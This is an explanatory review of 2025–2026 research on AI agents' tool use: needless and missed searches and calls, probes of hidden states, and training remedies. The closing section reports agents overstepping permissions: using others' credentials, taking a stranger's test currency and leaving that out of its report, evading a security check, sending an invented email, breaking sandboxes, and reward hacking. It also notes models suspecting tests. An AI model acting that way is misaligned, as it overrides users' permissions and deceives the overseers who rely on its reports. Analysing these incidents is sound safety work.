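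Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce unnecessary searching through training. They collected 10,000 pairs of responses from Qwen2.5 72B, each with one response that used tools and one that didn't. The training penalized tool use when both responses gave the same answer and rewarded it otherwise. Unnecessary searches fell from 47.3 percent to 40.1 percent. A separate change, which made the model attend more closely to material that matched its query, reduced its use of false information from 58.7 percent to 46.3 percent.

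Models from 2026 still trust search results too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 questions, with and without a fixed set of search results. When a model had answered correctly alone and the results contained a misleading answer, it switched to that answer in 33 to 40 percent of cases. With so few questions, these rates are uncertain (Claude Sonnet 5's could be anywhere from 14 to 55 percent), so the test can't rank the models.

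### Searching too little

Searching too little is at least as serious an error as searching too much. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two 7-billion-parameter models trained to search. The researchers examined each step of the models' answers to multi-step questions. When a model had searched, they asked it to repeat the step using only its memory and the preceding text. R1-Searcher succeeded for 20.2 percent of its searches and Search-R1 for 27.7 percent. Of the steps done without searching, R1-Searcher got 63 percent wrong and Search-R1 34 percent.

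About a quarter of the searches were unnecessary, but a third or more of the steps without a search contained an error. Not all of those errors come from searching too little, since a model can also reason badly from facts it already has. Still, a user who only tried to reduce the number of searches would be working on the smaller problem.

Wu and colleagues noticed that runs in which the model had low confidence in its search queries tended to end in wrong answers, so they developed a training method called β-GRPO. Ordinary outcome-based training rewards every attempt that ends in a right answer. β-GRPO also uses a measure of confidence, which is the lowest probability the model assigned to any token in its search queries. An attempt that includes a search scores 1 only if the answer is right and this probability exceeds 0.4.

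Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced needless searches in a 3-billion-parameter model from 21.1 to 19.9 percent, and errors in steps without a search from 42.0 to 34.7 percent. The average share of exactly right answers across seven test sets rose from 30.9 to 34.4 percent. The method was meant to make searches more confident, but it mainly made the model search when it should. For example, when asked which country the football club Sul América is in, the ordinary model reasoned that it was probably Brazil and never gave a definite answer, while the retrained model searched and answered "Brazil". The method works only on a model that already searches well; training from scratch with the new reward failed.

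Later studies have addressed each error. *SAAS* (2026), a training method aimed at over-searching, separates the decision to start searching from the decision to continue. Compared with outcome-based training, it led to 39.4 percent fewer searches on questions the model could answer from memory, and it also reduced redundant searches later in a run. On answering too early, *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from the SeekBench benchmark that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs.

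### More searches, better answers?

OverSearchQA and BrowseBench mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier. Models from 2026 differ greatly in how readily they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. For each model, they then repeated the prompts that had led it to search, this time with search switched off. Another language model scored the answers' factual accuracy out of 5.

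| Model | Prompts with a search | Accuracy with search | Same prompts without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, and with search its answers became slightly less accurate and less relevant, though more complete. Search helped the other three models. The scores are rough, since the graders came within one point of human annotators only 67 to 77 percent of the time. The design also can't detect under-searching, because nobody tested GPT-5.3-chat with search on the 860 prompts it answered without it. It did well on them, but they may have been easier.

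The standing instructions that developers give models explain part of the difference in how often they search, but the model itself matters more. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini the instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 of the prompts instead of 634. When they gave GPT-5.3-chat the instructions of o4-mini, it searched for only 169, up from 140.

Several other studies compare the number of searches with the quality of the result. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the best model, GLM 5.1, got 74.1 percent of the questions right with a median of 14 searches, while the worst, GPT-OSS-120B, got 38.0 percent right with a median of 33. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of browsing tasks about Korea, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. *CTIFoundry* (2026), which covers research on cyber threats,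 reports that accuracy fell steadily as the number of calls rose, and concludes that a long series of calls was never a sign of a successful investigation.

Long searches and wrong answers would go together even if every search helped, because hard questions cause both. A better test keeps the questions the same and changes the conditions. In *K-BrowseComp*, raising the limit from 10 to 20 searches changed one model's accuracy by −1 point and another's by +4. In *CTIFoundry*, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 12.3 calls per question with plain files and 5.1 with the same kind of material in an organized collection, and its accuracy score rose by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the excess had come from the state of the files, just as it came from noisy web text in the study by Xie and colleagues.

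Additional searches usually start to yield less early on. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026), the number of new facts that GPT-5 found per call dropped sharply within the first three calls. But continuing to search can improve accuracy. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can find the item that people in a conversation are referring to. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate but also made the most excess calls, averaging 6.27 on the tasks it solved. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged as few as 0.25 in one setting but was slightly less accurate. Gemini's extra searching looks wasteful on the tasks where it already had the answer, but it is probably also why Gemini solved more of the others.

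What an agent searches for next may matter more than how often it searches. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 on a demanding browsing benchmark. In the cases where GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to drop a candidate that didn't fit and return to the original clues, while Claude often kept searching within the same weak hypothesis. For example, if asked to identify a ramen shop from a description, Claude might first guess a well-known chain and keep looking up that chain even when the details didn't match.

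### Logs of real searches

Benchmarks may exaggerate how much models search in everyday use. Amani and colleagues also collected the chat histories of 613 volunteers, in which Claude searched in 2.6 percent of its turns and ChatGPT in 6.1 percent. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 83 percent of prompts. But the histories include older models and many turns that only continue a conversation, and the share of turns with a search was rising on all four platforms. When the chatbots searched, they typically sent two to four queries per prompt.

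A much larger record comes from DeepResearchGym, a search service that outside agents can call. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests from the second half of 2025, grouped into 3.97 million sessions. Almost half the sessions had only one query, and 90 percent of the rest had at most ten. The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, so they probably reflect developers' experiments more than consumers' questions.

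The researchers had a language model classify each change from one query to the next. In 32 percent of cases, the new query was nearly identical to the one before, and so were most of the results. Agents looking for a fact repeated themselves more as they went on, and by the ninth step 43 percent of their new queries were repetitions. Agents working on analytical questions explored more and repeated themselves about half as often overall. Agents of all kinds seldom broadened a query, though that is an obvious thing to try when a narrow one fails.

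The third of follow-up queries that repeat earlier ones may not all be wasted. A repeated query may be a deliberate check, and the logs don't record whether the agent ever found the right answer. Ning and colleagues therefore treat repetition only as a possible sign that an agent is stuck. They suggest testing software that detects a run of near-identical queries and then tries a broader one or prompts a person to step in.

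## Why models call tools they do not need

A model may start a calculator for a sum it gets right every time. Being stuck might explain why an agent repeats a failed query, but it doesn't explain this. Four papers that first appeared in April and May 2026 offer explanations. The model may misjudge what it knows. Its internal state may correctly register whether it needs help, but the model may act against it. It may lean toward calling a tool even when the internal evidence is balanced. Or its training may not have penalized tool calls. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but some of the evidence for one counts against another.

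### Misjudged knowledge

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,319 school word problems and 60 problems from the AIME competition, with and without a Python interpreter. Each model first tried every problem eight times without Python, and the problems it got right at least half the time counted as easy for that model. With Python available, the models averaged 0.93 calls per easy school problem and barely more per hard one. Their accuracy on the easy problems also fell by 3.3 to 14.5 points, depending on the type of model. The group concludes that models underestimate their own knowledge and that the needless calls then clutter the context.

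Some of the lost accuracy comes from the way the group sorted the problems. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem. In eight attempts, it will get at least four right 64 percent of the time, and the problem will count as easy, with an average score of 61 percent. Otherwise the problem will count as hard, with an average score of 31 percent. If the same model runs again, with no tool and no other change, it will average 50 percent on both groups. It will seem to have lost 11 points on easy problems and gained 19 on hard ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects the study because the group apparently used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to set the baseline.

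The last column below averages accuracy on the easy and hard problems, weighted by the number of each, which removes the effect of the sorting. Each arrow goes from accuracy without Python to accuracy with it.

| Model | Calls per easy problem | Easy school problems | Hard school problems | All school problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 11.2% → 17.0% | 95.3% → 91.5% |
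| Gemini 3 | 0.86 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 11.9% → 62.9% | 85.2% → 83.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 26.1% → 54.5% | 89.2% → 87.2% |

Gemini 3 lost 11.5 points on easy problems but only 2.2 overall, though the overall figure also includes any real gains from Python on hard problems. GLM-4.6 gained 28.4 points on hard problems with an average of 0.10 calls per problem. Even if every call had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the calls could account for at most 10 of those points.

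Sorting explains little of GPT-5.2's loss, because its overall accuracy fell by almost as much. The calls can't explain much of it either. At most one in ten of its attempts at easy problems contained a call, so calls could have caused the whole 4.27-point loss only if they turned more than 40 percent of those attempts from right to wrong. Something else in the setup probably lowered the score, perhaps the changed prompt or the required answer format. The AIME results also suggest a problem with the setup. On the competition problems it had found easy, GPT-5.2 dropped from 99.8 to 52.3 percent once it had Python, whereas the much older o3 got nearly everything right on the 2025 AIME with Python.

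The paper also contains a better gauge of knowledge. The group had several models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools, enough to bring the element of chance down to a point or two. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90 percent of the time alone. On problems it solved less than 20 percent of the time, it often made no call at all. Python began to lower its accuracy at a solo success rate of about 80 percent. (The paper gives the same model only 0.56 calls per easy school problem elsewhere and doesn't explain the difference.)

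So the number of tool calls doesn't follow the model's ability. The model may misjudge its ability, or it may judge correctly and then act on something else. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which.

### A signal that does not reach the action

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question ten times without tools. If it failed even once, the researchers counted the question as needing the tool. They then offered a calculator or a search engine and recorded what the model did.

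| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missed calls | Facts: needless calls | Facts: missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

The figures are shares of all questions. Missed calls outnumber needless ones in six of the eight comparisons. The strict definition inflates the number of missed calls somewhat, because a model that answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of failing at least once in ten tries, even though its need (the shortfall from a full score) is only 0.10.

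Cheng and colleagues trained two probes to find out where the errors arise. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fitted weight, adds up the results and returns yes or no. One probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether the model was about to call it. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but the probe for need was weaker on factual questions, probably because length indicates the difficulty of a sum but not of a factual question.

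The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. If the two directions coincided, a state that signaled need would also push the model toward a call. They partly coincided in some middle layers, but were nearly perpendicular in the last layers at the end of the question, where the model produces its first output token. This held for Llama 3.1 70B as well. The near-perpendicular angle is weaker evidence of a disconnect between need and calling than it looks, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two probes with different directions can also give similar results.

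In a more practical test, the group let the probe for need make the decision, forcing a tool call when it predicted need and blocking the call otherwise. The test used questions that were not used to train the probe. The table shows how often the decision was wrong. For comparison, the last column gives the error rate of a crude rule, never calling the tool, which equals the share of all questions that needed the tool.

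| Model and task | Model decides | Probe decides | Never call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The probe beat the model every time. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, though, simply removing the calculator would have produced most of the improvement. The Llama results are more convincing because the probe had to separate two large groups of questions and did so far better than the model.

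Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a stronger signal with their own test, When2Tool. Its 18 environments cover calculation, factual knowledge and procedures such as tracing a program by hand. Tasks range from easy ("20 + 20") to nearly impossible without a tool, such as arithmetic with trillions or questions about invented people. A probe on six models ranked a task that needed the tool above one that didn't 89 to 96 percent of the time. The estimators in the May study of need and utility scored 55 to 80 percent on paragraphs about real names and terms.

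The extreme tasks probably raised the probe's success rate, since a probe can do well by detecting large numbers or unfamiliar names. But it still succeeded 83 to 96 percent of the time among tasks of the same difficulty level, so it was detecting more than the difficulty level.

This can be partly reconciled with the view of Zeng and colleagues that models misjudge what they know. Cheng and colleagues also asked their models outright whether a tool was necessary. On arithmetic, the replies correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Llama 3.1 8B said a tool was unnecessary for all 817 factual questions. A model can therefore be wrong about its need when asked, even though a probe can extract a much better estimate from its hidden states.

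The two findings are compatible if a model can have usable information about its own ability and still misjudge it. On arithmetic, the probes are strong evidence that models have this information. On factual questions, a probe still got 16 to 20 percent of the decisions wrong, so missing information remains a substantial part of the problem. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe detects. Cheng and colleagues could make a model call a tool or refrain from calling one by shifting its hidden state along the direction for action, usually with over 90 percent success. They had no such test for whether the model uses its information about need, and they call that result correlational.

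Larger models' statements also show a gap between recognizing that a tool is unnecessary and acting on that judgment. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 often used a tool after correctly stating that it didn't need one.

### A lean toward calling

A model might also call tools too often because it is biased toward calling from the start. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied six small open models on When2Call, a benchmark in which some requests lack necessary details. For instance, a user asks for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device. The model should ask for the missing details, but it often calls the music service anyway. The models called 92 to 99 percent of the time when a call was right, but held back only 2 to 42 percent of the time when it was wrong.

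The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a hidden state as a small number of active features chosen from thousands. They collected the features that were more active before a call and those that were more active before a question to the user. The difference between the two average activations is the margin, *m*. They then fitted this formula to the model's decisions:

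probability of a call = σ(β*m* + β₀)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. If only the balance of features mattered, β₀ would be 0 and the model would call a tool half the time when the two sides were equally active (*m* = 0). For Qwen3.5-4B, β was 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, so the model called a tool 89 percent of the time at that point. The features for asking had to exceed those for calling by 0.53 before the probability of a call fell to 50 percent. All six models were biased toward calling.

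The definition of balance is open to question because the two groups contain different features, so equal average activation need not mean equal evidence. Shi and colleagues checked this by retraining the autoencoder with different settings, and the lean appeared in 34 of 36 cases. Its size was less stable. For Ministral-3-8B, the probability of a call at balance ranged from 43 to 91 percent.

They also shifted the hidden states just enough to cancel the estimated lean. The rate at which Qwen3.5-9B correctly held back rose from 37.6 to 54.6 percent, while its rate of correct calls fell from 96.5 to 91.7 percent. This is decent evidence that the lean contributes to needless calls. But nearly three quarters of this model's failures to hold back remained, and the method did nothing for one Gemma model and made another worse.

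A general tendency to call tools is also hard to reconcile with the missed calls that Cheng and colleagues found. But the two groups studied different choices. Shi and colleagues compared calling a tool with asking the user, and left out cases where the model answered from memory. A model may well prefer calling a tool to asking the user, and prefer answering from memory to either.

Reasoning helps a model decide whether to call a tool. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-4B correctly held back in 59.3 percent of cases, up from 36.3, and still made nearly as many of the right calls. Its bias toward calling a tool when the evidence was balanced did not shrink. Reasoning seems to have strengthened the evidence that a request lacked necessary information. That gap is visible in the text when a user asks for a song without naming it, but a model reasoning about its own knowledge has no such text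 to inspect.

### When calls cost nothing

Reinforcement learning often uses an outcome-only reward, which depends only on the model's final answer and not on how it got there. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time without a tool call and 91 percent with one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.90 without the call and 0.91 with it, so training will favor the call, however slow or expensive it is. If each call reduces the reward by 0.05, the average with one call drops to 0.86, and training will favor answering directly.

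In general, training favors a tool call when its benefit exceeds the penalty for making it. If there is no penalty, even one more right answer in 10,000 is enough. So a model could judge its own knowledge perfectly and still learn to make calls that no user would pay for.

When Zeng and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on mathematics problems with an outcome-only reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per competition problem. They also argue that models trained this way generally make more calls, based on a comparison in which four such models made 65 percent more than six ordinary open models. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the rise during training, because the difference comes from a single model, ReTool-32B, and the other three average the same number of calls as the ordinary models.

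To test the cause, the researchers continued the training with a penalty for tool calls. A wrong answer scored −1, and a right answer scored 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls, so every right answer still scored higher than a wrong one. The algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. For example, a group of four attempts at a problem might include one wrong answer and three right answers that used 0, 2 and 8 calls. Under the outcome-only reward, all three right attempts score 0.5 above the average, and training strengthens them equally. With the penalty, they score 0.63, 0.53 and 0.23 above it, so training favors the attempt without calls.

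The results below give the accuracy, with the average number of calls per problem in brackets.

| Model and reward | School problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before this training | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, charge for calls | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
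| 32B, charge for calls | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Averaged over the three sets, the penalty for tool calls reduced their number by 66.7 percent for the 7B model and, by the group's count, 60.7 percent for the 32B model. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose slightly for the 32B model. Most of the calls that outcome-only training had added were therefore unnecessary, although that training also made the 7B model far better at mathematics. The penalty may have lowered the 7B model's score on the 2024 competition, which fell by 4.2 points, but each year's set has only 30 problems, so the drop could be due to chance.

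The lack of a penalty for tool calls can't fully explain why models make unnecessary ones. Where a tool lowers accuracy, a reward based only on the final answer should discourage its use, because attempts without it score better on average. Yet Qwen3-8B kept calling Python on problems it did better without. Perhaps a habit that helps on hard training problems carries over to easy ones. Training of this kind may do little to correct the habit, because when every attempt at an easy problem is right, all the scores are the same and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

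The lean toward calling also seems to begin before this kind of training. Shi and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which Qwen released before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. At balance, it called 96 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the finished model. On requests where it should not have called, it did so in 64.2 percent of cases, against 60.4 percent for the finished model. For this model and this choice, later training reduced the tendency to call, though outcome-only reward can still multiply calls, as it did in the mathematics experiment. The base model's training data may already have included many examples of tool use, in which calls are far more common than decisions not to call.

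### Instructions the user never sees

A developer can also cause needless calls if the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, urges the model to search. A company worried about outdated answers might require a search for any question that could concern recent events. The user doesn't see this instruction and may think the model searched without being told to. Divia Eden didn't ask o3 for a research project with 20 sources, but OpenAI's instructions may have encouraged one.

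Less direct wording may have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues reproduce a system prompt with an instruction to answer from current knowledge if no function is available. Read literally, this instruction allows the model to answer from memory only when it has no tool to call.

Instructions explain only part of the behavior. When Amani and colleagues swapped system prompts between models, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Some models make unnecessary tool calls even when the prompt doesn't encourage them. Under a neutral prompt in the When2Tool tests, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

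The right fix for unnecessary tool calls depends on whether the model was following instructions. If its developer told it to search, the model's judgment may be fine, and the developer could change the prompt. Retraining the model to search less would make it worse at following instructions.

### What the remedies could break

Changing the prompt is easy but imprecise. Sun and colleagues compared several prompt wordings against their own method. In their method, a probe reads the model's hidden state, and the software then begins the response with a suitable sentence, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool," which the model continues. The changes are averages over six models, relative to a neutral prompt.

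| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 points | −1.9 points |
| Prompt: tools are expensive, use sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 points | −11.1 points |
| The same, with reasoning about need first | −1.00 | −19.7 points | −29.3 points |
| Probe and opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 points | −0.8 points |

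Asking the models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Warning them about expense removed as many calls as the probe did, but it also removed calls that hard tasks needed, so accuracy fell five times as much. When asked to reason first, the Llama models wrote that they would use a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent.

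Prompting a model to ask the user for missing details can also make it call tools too rarely. Shi and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to ask before acting if a request lacked necessary details. Ministral-3-8B then held back correctly in 87.1 percent of cases, up from 41.7, but it made only 35.9 percent of the calls it should have made, down from 92.0. Such an assistant would keep asking for details the user had already given. The instructions that raised abstention in OverSearchQA had a much smaller side effect.

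The probe method reduced calls by 38 percent overall and, on a separate set of search tasks, by up to 56 percent without losing accuracy. It needs access to hidden states, which companies usually don't give to outside programmers. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, so Sun and colleagues also had to force the format of those models' responses. Forcing the format leaves no room for correction if the probe is wrong.

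Preference training can reduce a model's tool calls. Zeng and colleagues collected pairs of responses to the same school problem, one with few or no calls and one with many, and trained the model to favor the first. ReTool-32B's calls fell by 82.8 percent, which matches a drop from 3.09, its rate on easy school problems, to 0.53. On the 2025 AIME, its calls fell only from 3.1 to 2.5 and its accuracy rose, so it did not stop using Python altogether. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by 22.7 percent. Training on such pairs would reduce calls whatever had caused them, including a reward that did not penalize them, so these results do not by themselves confirm, as the group takes them to, that models misjudge their knowledge.

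SMART, which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues published in February 2025, was an earlier attempt to train this kind of restraint. The model learns from worked solutions that mark which steps need a tool and explain why. The group reported 24 percent fewer tool calls and better results. Cheng and colleagues object that such labels ignore differences between models. A model trained on labels that don't fit its abilities could learn to skip calls it needs. Sun and colleagues found that supervised training on 900 and then 6,000 examples did not consistently reduce calls.

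A penalty for tool calls built into the reward adapts to the model, since each model's own successes and failures determine whether a call raises its total reward. People still choose the size of the penalty, and 0.05 may be far too large for a medical question. A penalty per call can also encourage a mild form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended. For example, the model could pack several computations into one long script, which reduces the number of calls but not the amount of work.

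Zeng and colleagues tested preference training and the penalty for tool calls only on mathematics, with Python as the tool. The answer to a school math problem doesn't change, so rewarding Qwen for relying on its memory does no harm there. Relying on memory would be a fault when a model is asked for the richest person in China, because that answer can change, and a math test could not detect this fault. Fewer calls also leave the user with less to check. If a model has learned to multiply two long numbers without calling Python, the user gets only the answer, with no script to rerun.

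## Improvised methods and the limits of permission

Ethan Mollick once asked o3 for a film. The model had no tool for making one, so it began drawing the frames itself. Nobody had suggested this method, but few users would object to it. They would probably object if an agent couldn't log in to an account and used a colleague's instead. In both cases, the model looks for another method because the obvious one is unavailable.

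An *improvised method* is a way of doing the task that the user didn't name and wouldn't have expected. It is a *workaround* if the model uses it because the ordinary way is blocked or missing, as with the film. An agent *oversteps* when it uses means or access, or causes side effects, that the user or developer didn't permit. Many workarounds don't overstep, and an agent can overstep while using an ordinary method. For example, deleting old messages is an ordinary way to tidy an inbox, but an agent that does so oversteps if the user asked only for suggestions.

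When judging an improvised method, it helps to ask whether the user wanted the result, whether anyone had permitted the method, and whether the model told the user what it did. Permission is usually the hardest to settle, because users don't mention most of the things an agent might do. Telling the user afterwards doesn't make up for missing permission, but it lets the user object, repair any damage, or forbid the method next time.

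### From harmless to forbidden

| What the model did | End wanted? | Means permitted? | User told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew the frames of a film | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted an offer for its user's keyboard | Probably | By the settings, yes | Unclear |
| Fetched public data with someone else's credentials | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Spent a stranger's worthless test currency | Yes | No | No |
| Evaded a security check to get at private solutions | Doubtful | No | Yes |

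According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard belonging to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer, but he had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt, and the software recorded a wider permission than he thought he had given. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt.

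OpenAI's agents had ordinary research questions to answer, and when the usual methods failed, some of them tried others. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* separates these incidents by seriousness. On two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, agents read public information in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, but without using anyone's credentials. An agent also obtained public data from the US Census Bureau, using a developer's credentials that it had found online. At the Department of Education, an agent that appeared to be OpenAI's attempted a crude hack, which failed. The agents may not have been looking for anything secret in any of these cases, but only those on the SEC sites kept to information and access open to everybody.

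An OpenAI research model needed test currency to try out a program on Sepolia, a practice network for developers. It couldn't get any in the usual way, so it took some from another person's wallet. The currency was worth nothing, which makes the case a useful test of whether overstepping requires harm. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model raised the ethical question in its reasoning, then treated the funds as effectively abandoned. Its final report omitted where the currency came from, and OpenAI discovered the incident three months later. OpenAI said a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission".

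The last case shows that disclosing a method doesn't make it permitted. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security check stopped its first attempt. The model then evaded the check and said in its comments to the user that it was doing so. The user, unlike the wallet's owner, could have intervened, but nobody had agreed to what the model did.

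### "Overly agentic" behavior in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, uses the phrase "overly agentic" for unapproved actions that solve a problem in a way the user did not intend. Anthropic had collected hundreds of observations from staff who used the model before release. One staff member asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it used an access token even though it had information showing that the token belonged to somebody else.

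Another task required information from the company's internal knowledge base, which the model had no tool to search. It used the staff member's Slack account to ask a question in a public channel. It is less clear whether this exceeded the model's permission, because the user had deliberately given it broad access to the computer, but letting an agent use a computer is different from letting it post to colleagues in the user's name. In a third case, the model used an internal feature through a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for another purpose would be fired.

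Other complaints concerned side effects. In one case, the model treated a process it had started as broken and shut down every process the user was running on that system. In another, it destroyed a user's existing changes to some code. Both times the model did far more than the job required, though its methods were not especially inventive.

Anthropic then built a test. It altered tasks that a model performs through a graphical interface, by clicking and typing as a person would, so that the intended solution was impossible. It also planted an obviously unwanted shortcut in each. Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5 did, but it devised workarounds of its own more often than earlier models. Anthropic gives these examples:

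- Asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it.
- Asked to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag.
- When a web page's interface was broken, it frequently used other technical means, although its instructions restricted it to the interface.

All three count as over-eager, but they aren't equally bad. In the case of the broken interface, the user may well have got what they wanted, though by a forbidden method. The new repository is useless but easy to remove. The invented email doesn't even help the user, because the recipient gets a false message that nobody can reliably take back. Anthropic reports a single rate of over-eagerness, which doesn't show which of these behaviors a model tends toward. The rate also comes from tasks where the only proper response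 was to stop and report the problem, so it will be higher than in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible.

Anthropic repeated the test with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged such behavior. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 continued to improvise when the prompt discouraged it. Instructions worked better in other tests. On impossible coding tasks, telling the model to report unreasonable tasks cut its rate of reward hacking from 50 to 23 percent. In more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, instructions to follow the user's wishes and check in when unsure made it noticeably more careful about destructive actions. Such instructions are worth including, but developers can't rely on them alone.

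### Later models

Anthropic's later models appear to overstep less. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, made all the usual overeager mistakes but less often than any model before it. He added that a more capable model will get more important work and less supervision, so each mistake can do more damage. The total number of incidents can also rise as the rate falls. If a new model oversteps half as often per task but is given four times as many tasks, there will be twice as many incidents.

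Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, lists no new concerning alignment properties. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi noted a milder problem in the biology tests, where the model misjudged the scope of tasks and over-engineered its work. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the new rating.

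The latest results come from a different test, in which Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

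| Model | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Between September and November, the rate for the Mythos line fell from about one in five to about one in thirty. This is a large improvement on a test that rewards overstepping, since a model that stays within its limits usually fails. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion, more often than any other recent Claude model, that they were being tested. Anthropic admits that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

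In September, Mint reports, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while researching public statistics. The model had trouble finding the figures and then took actions nobody had permitted. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The company has since added stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring to similar tests.

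### How often agents overstep

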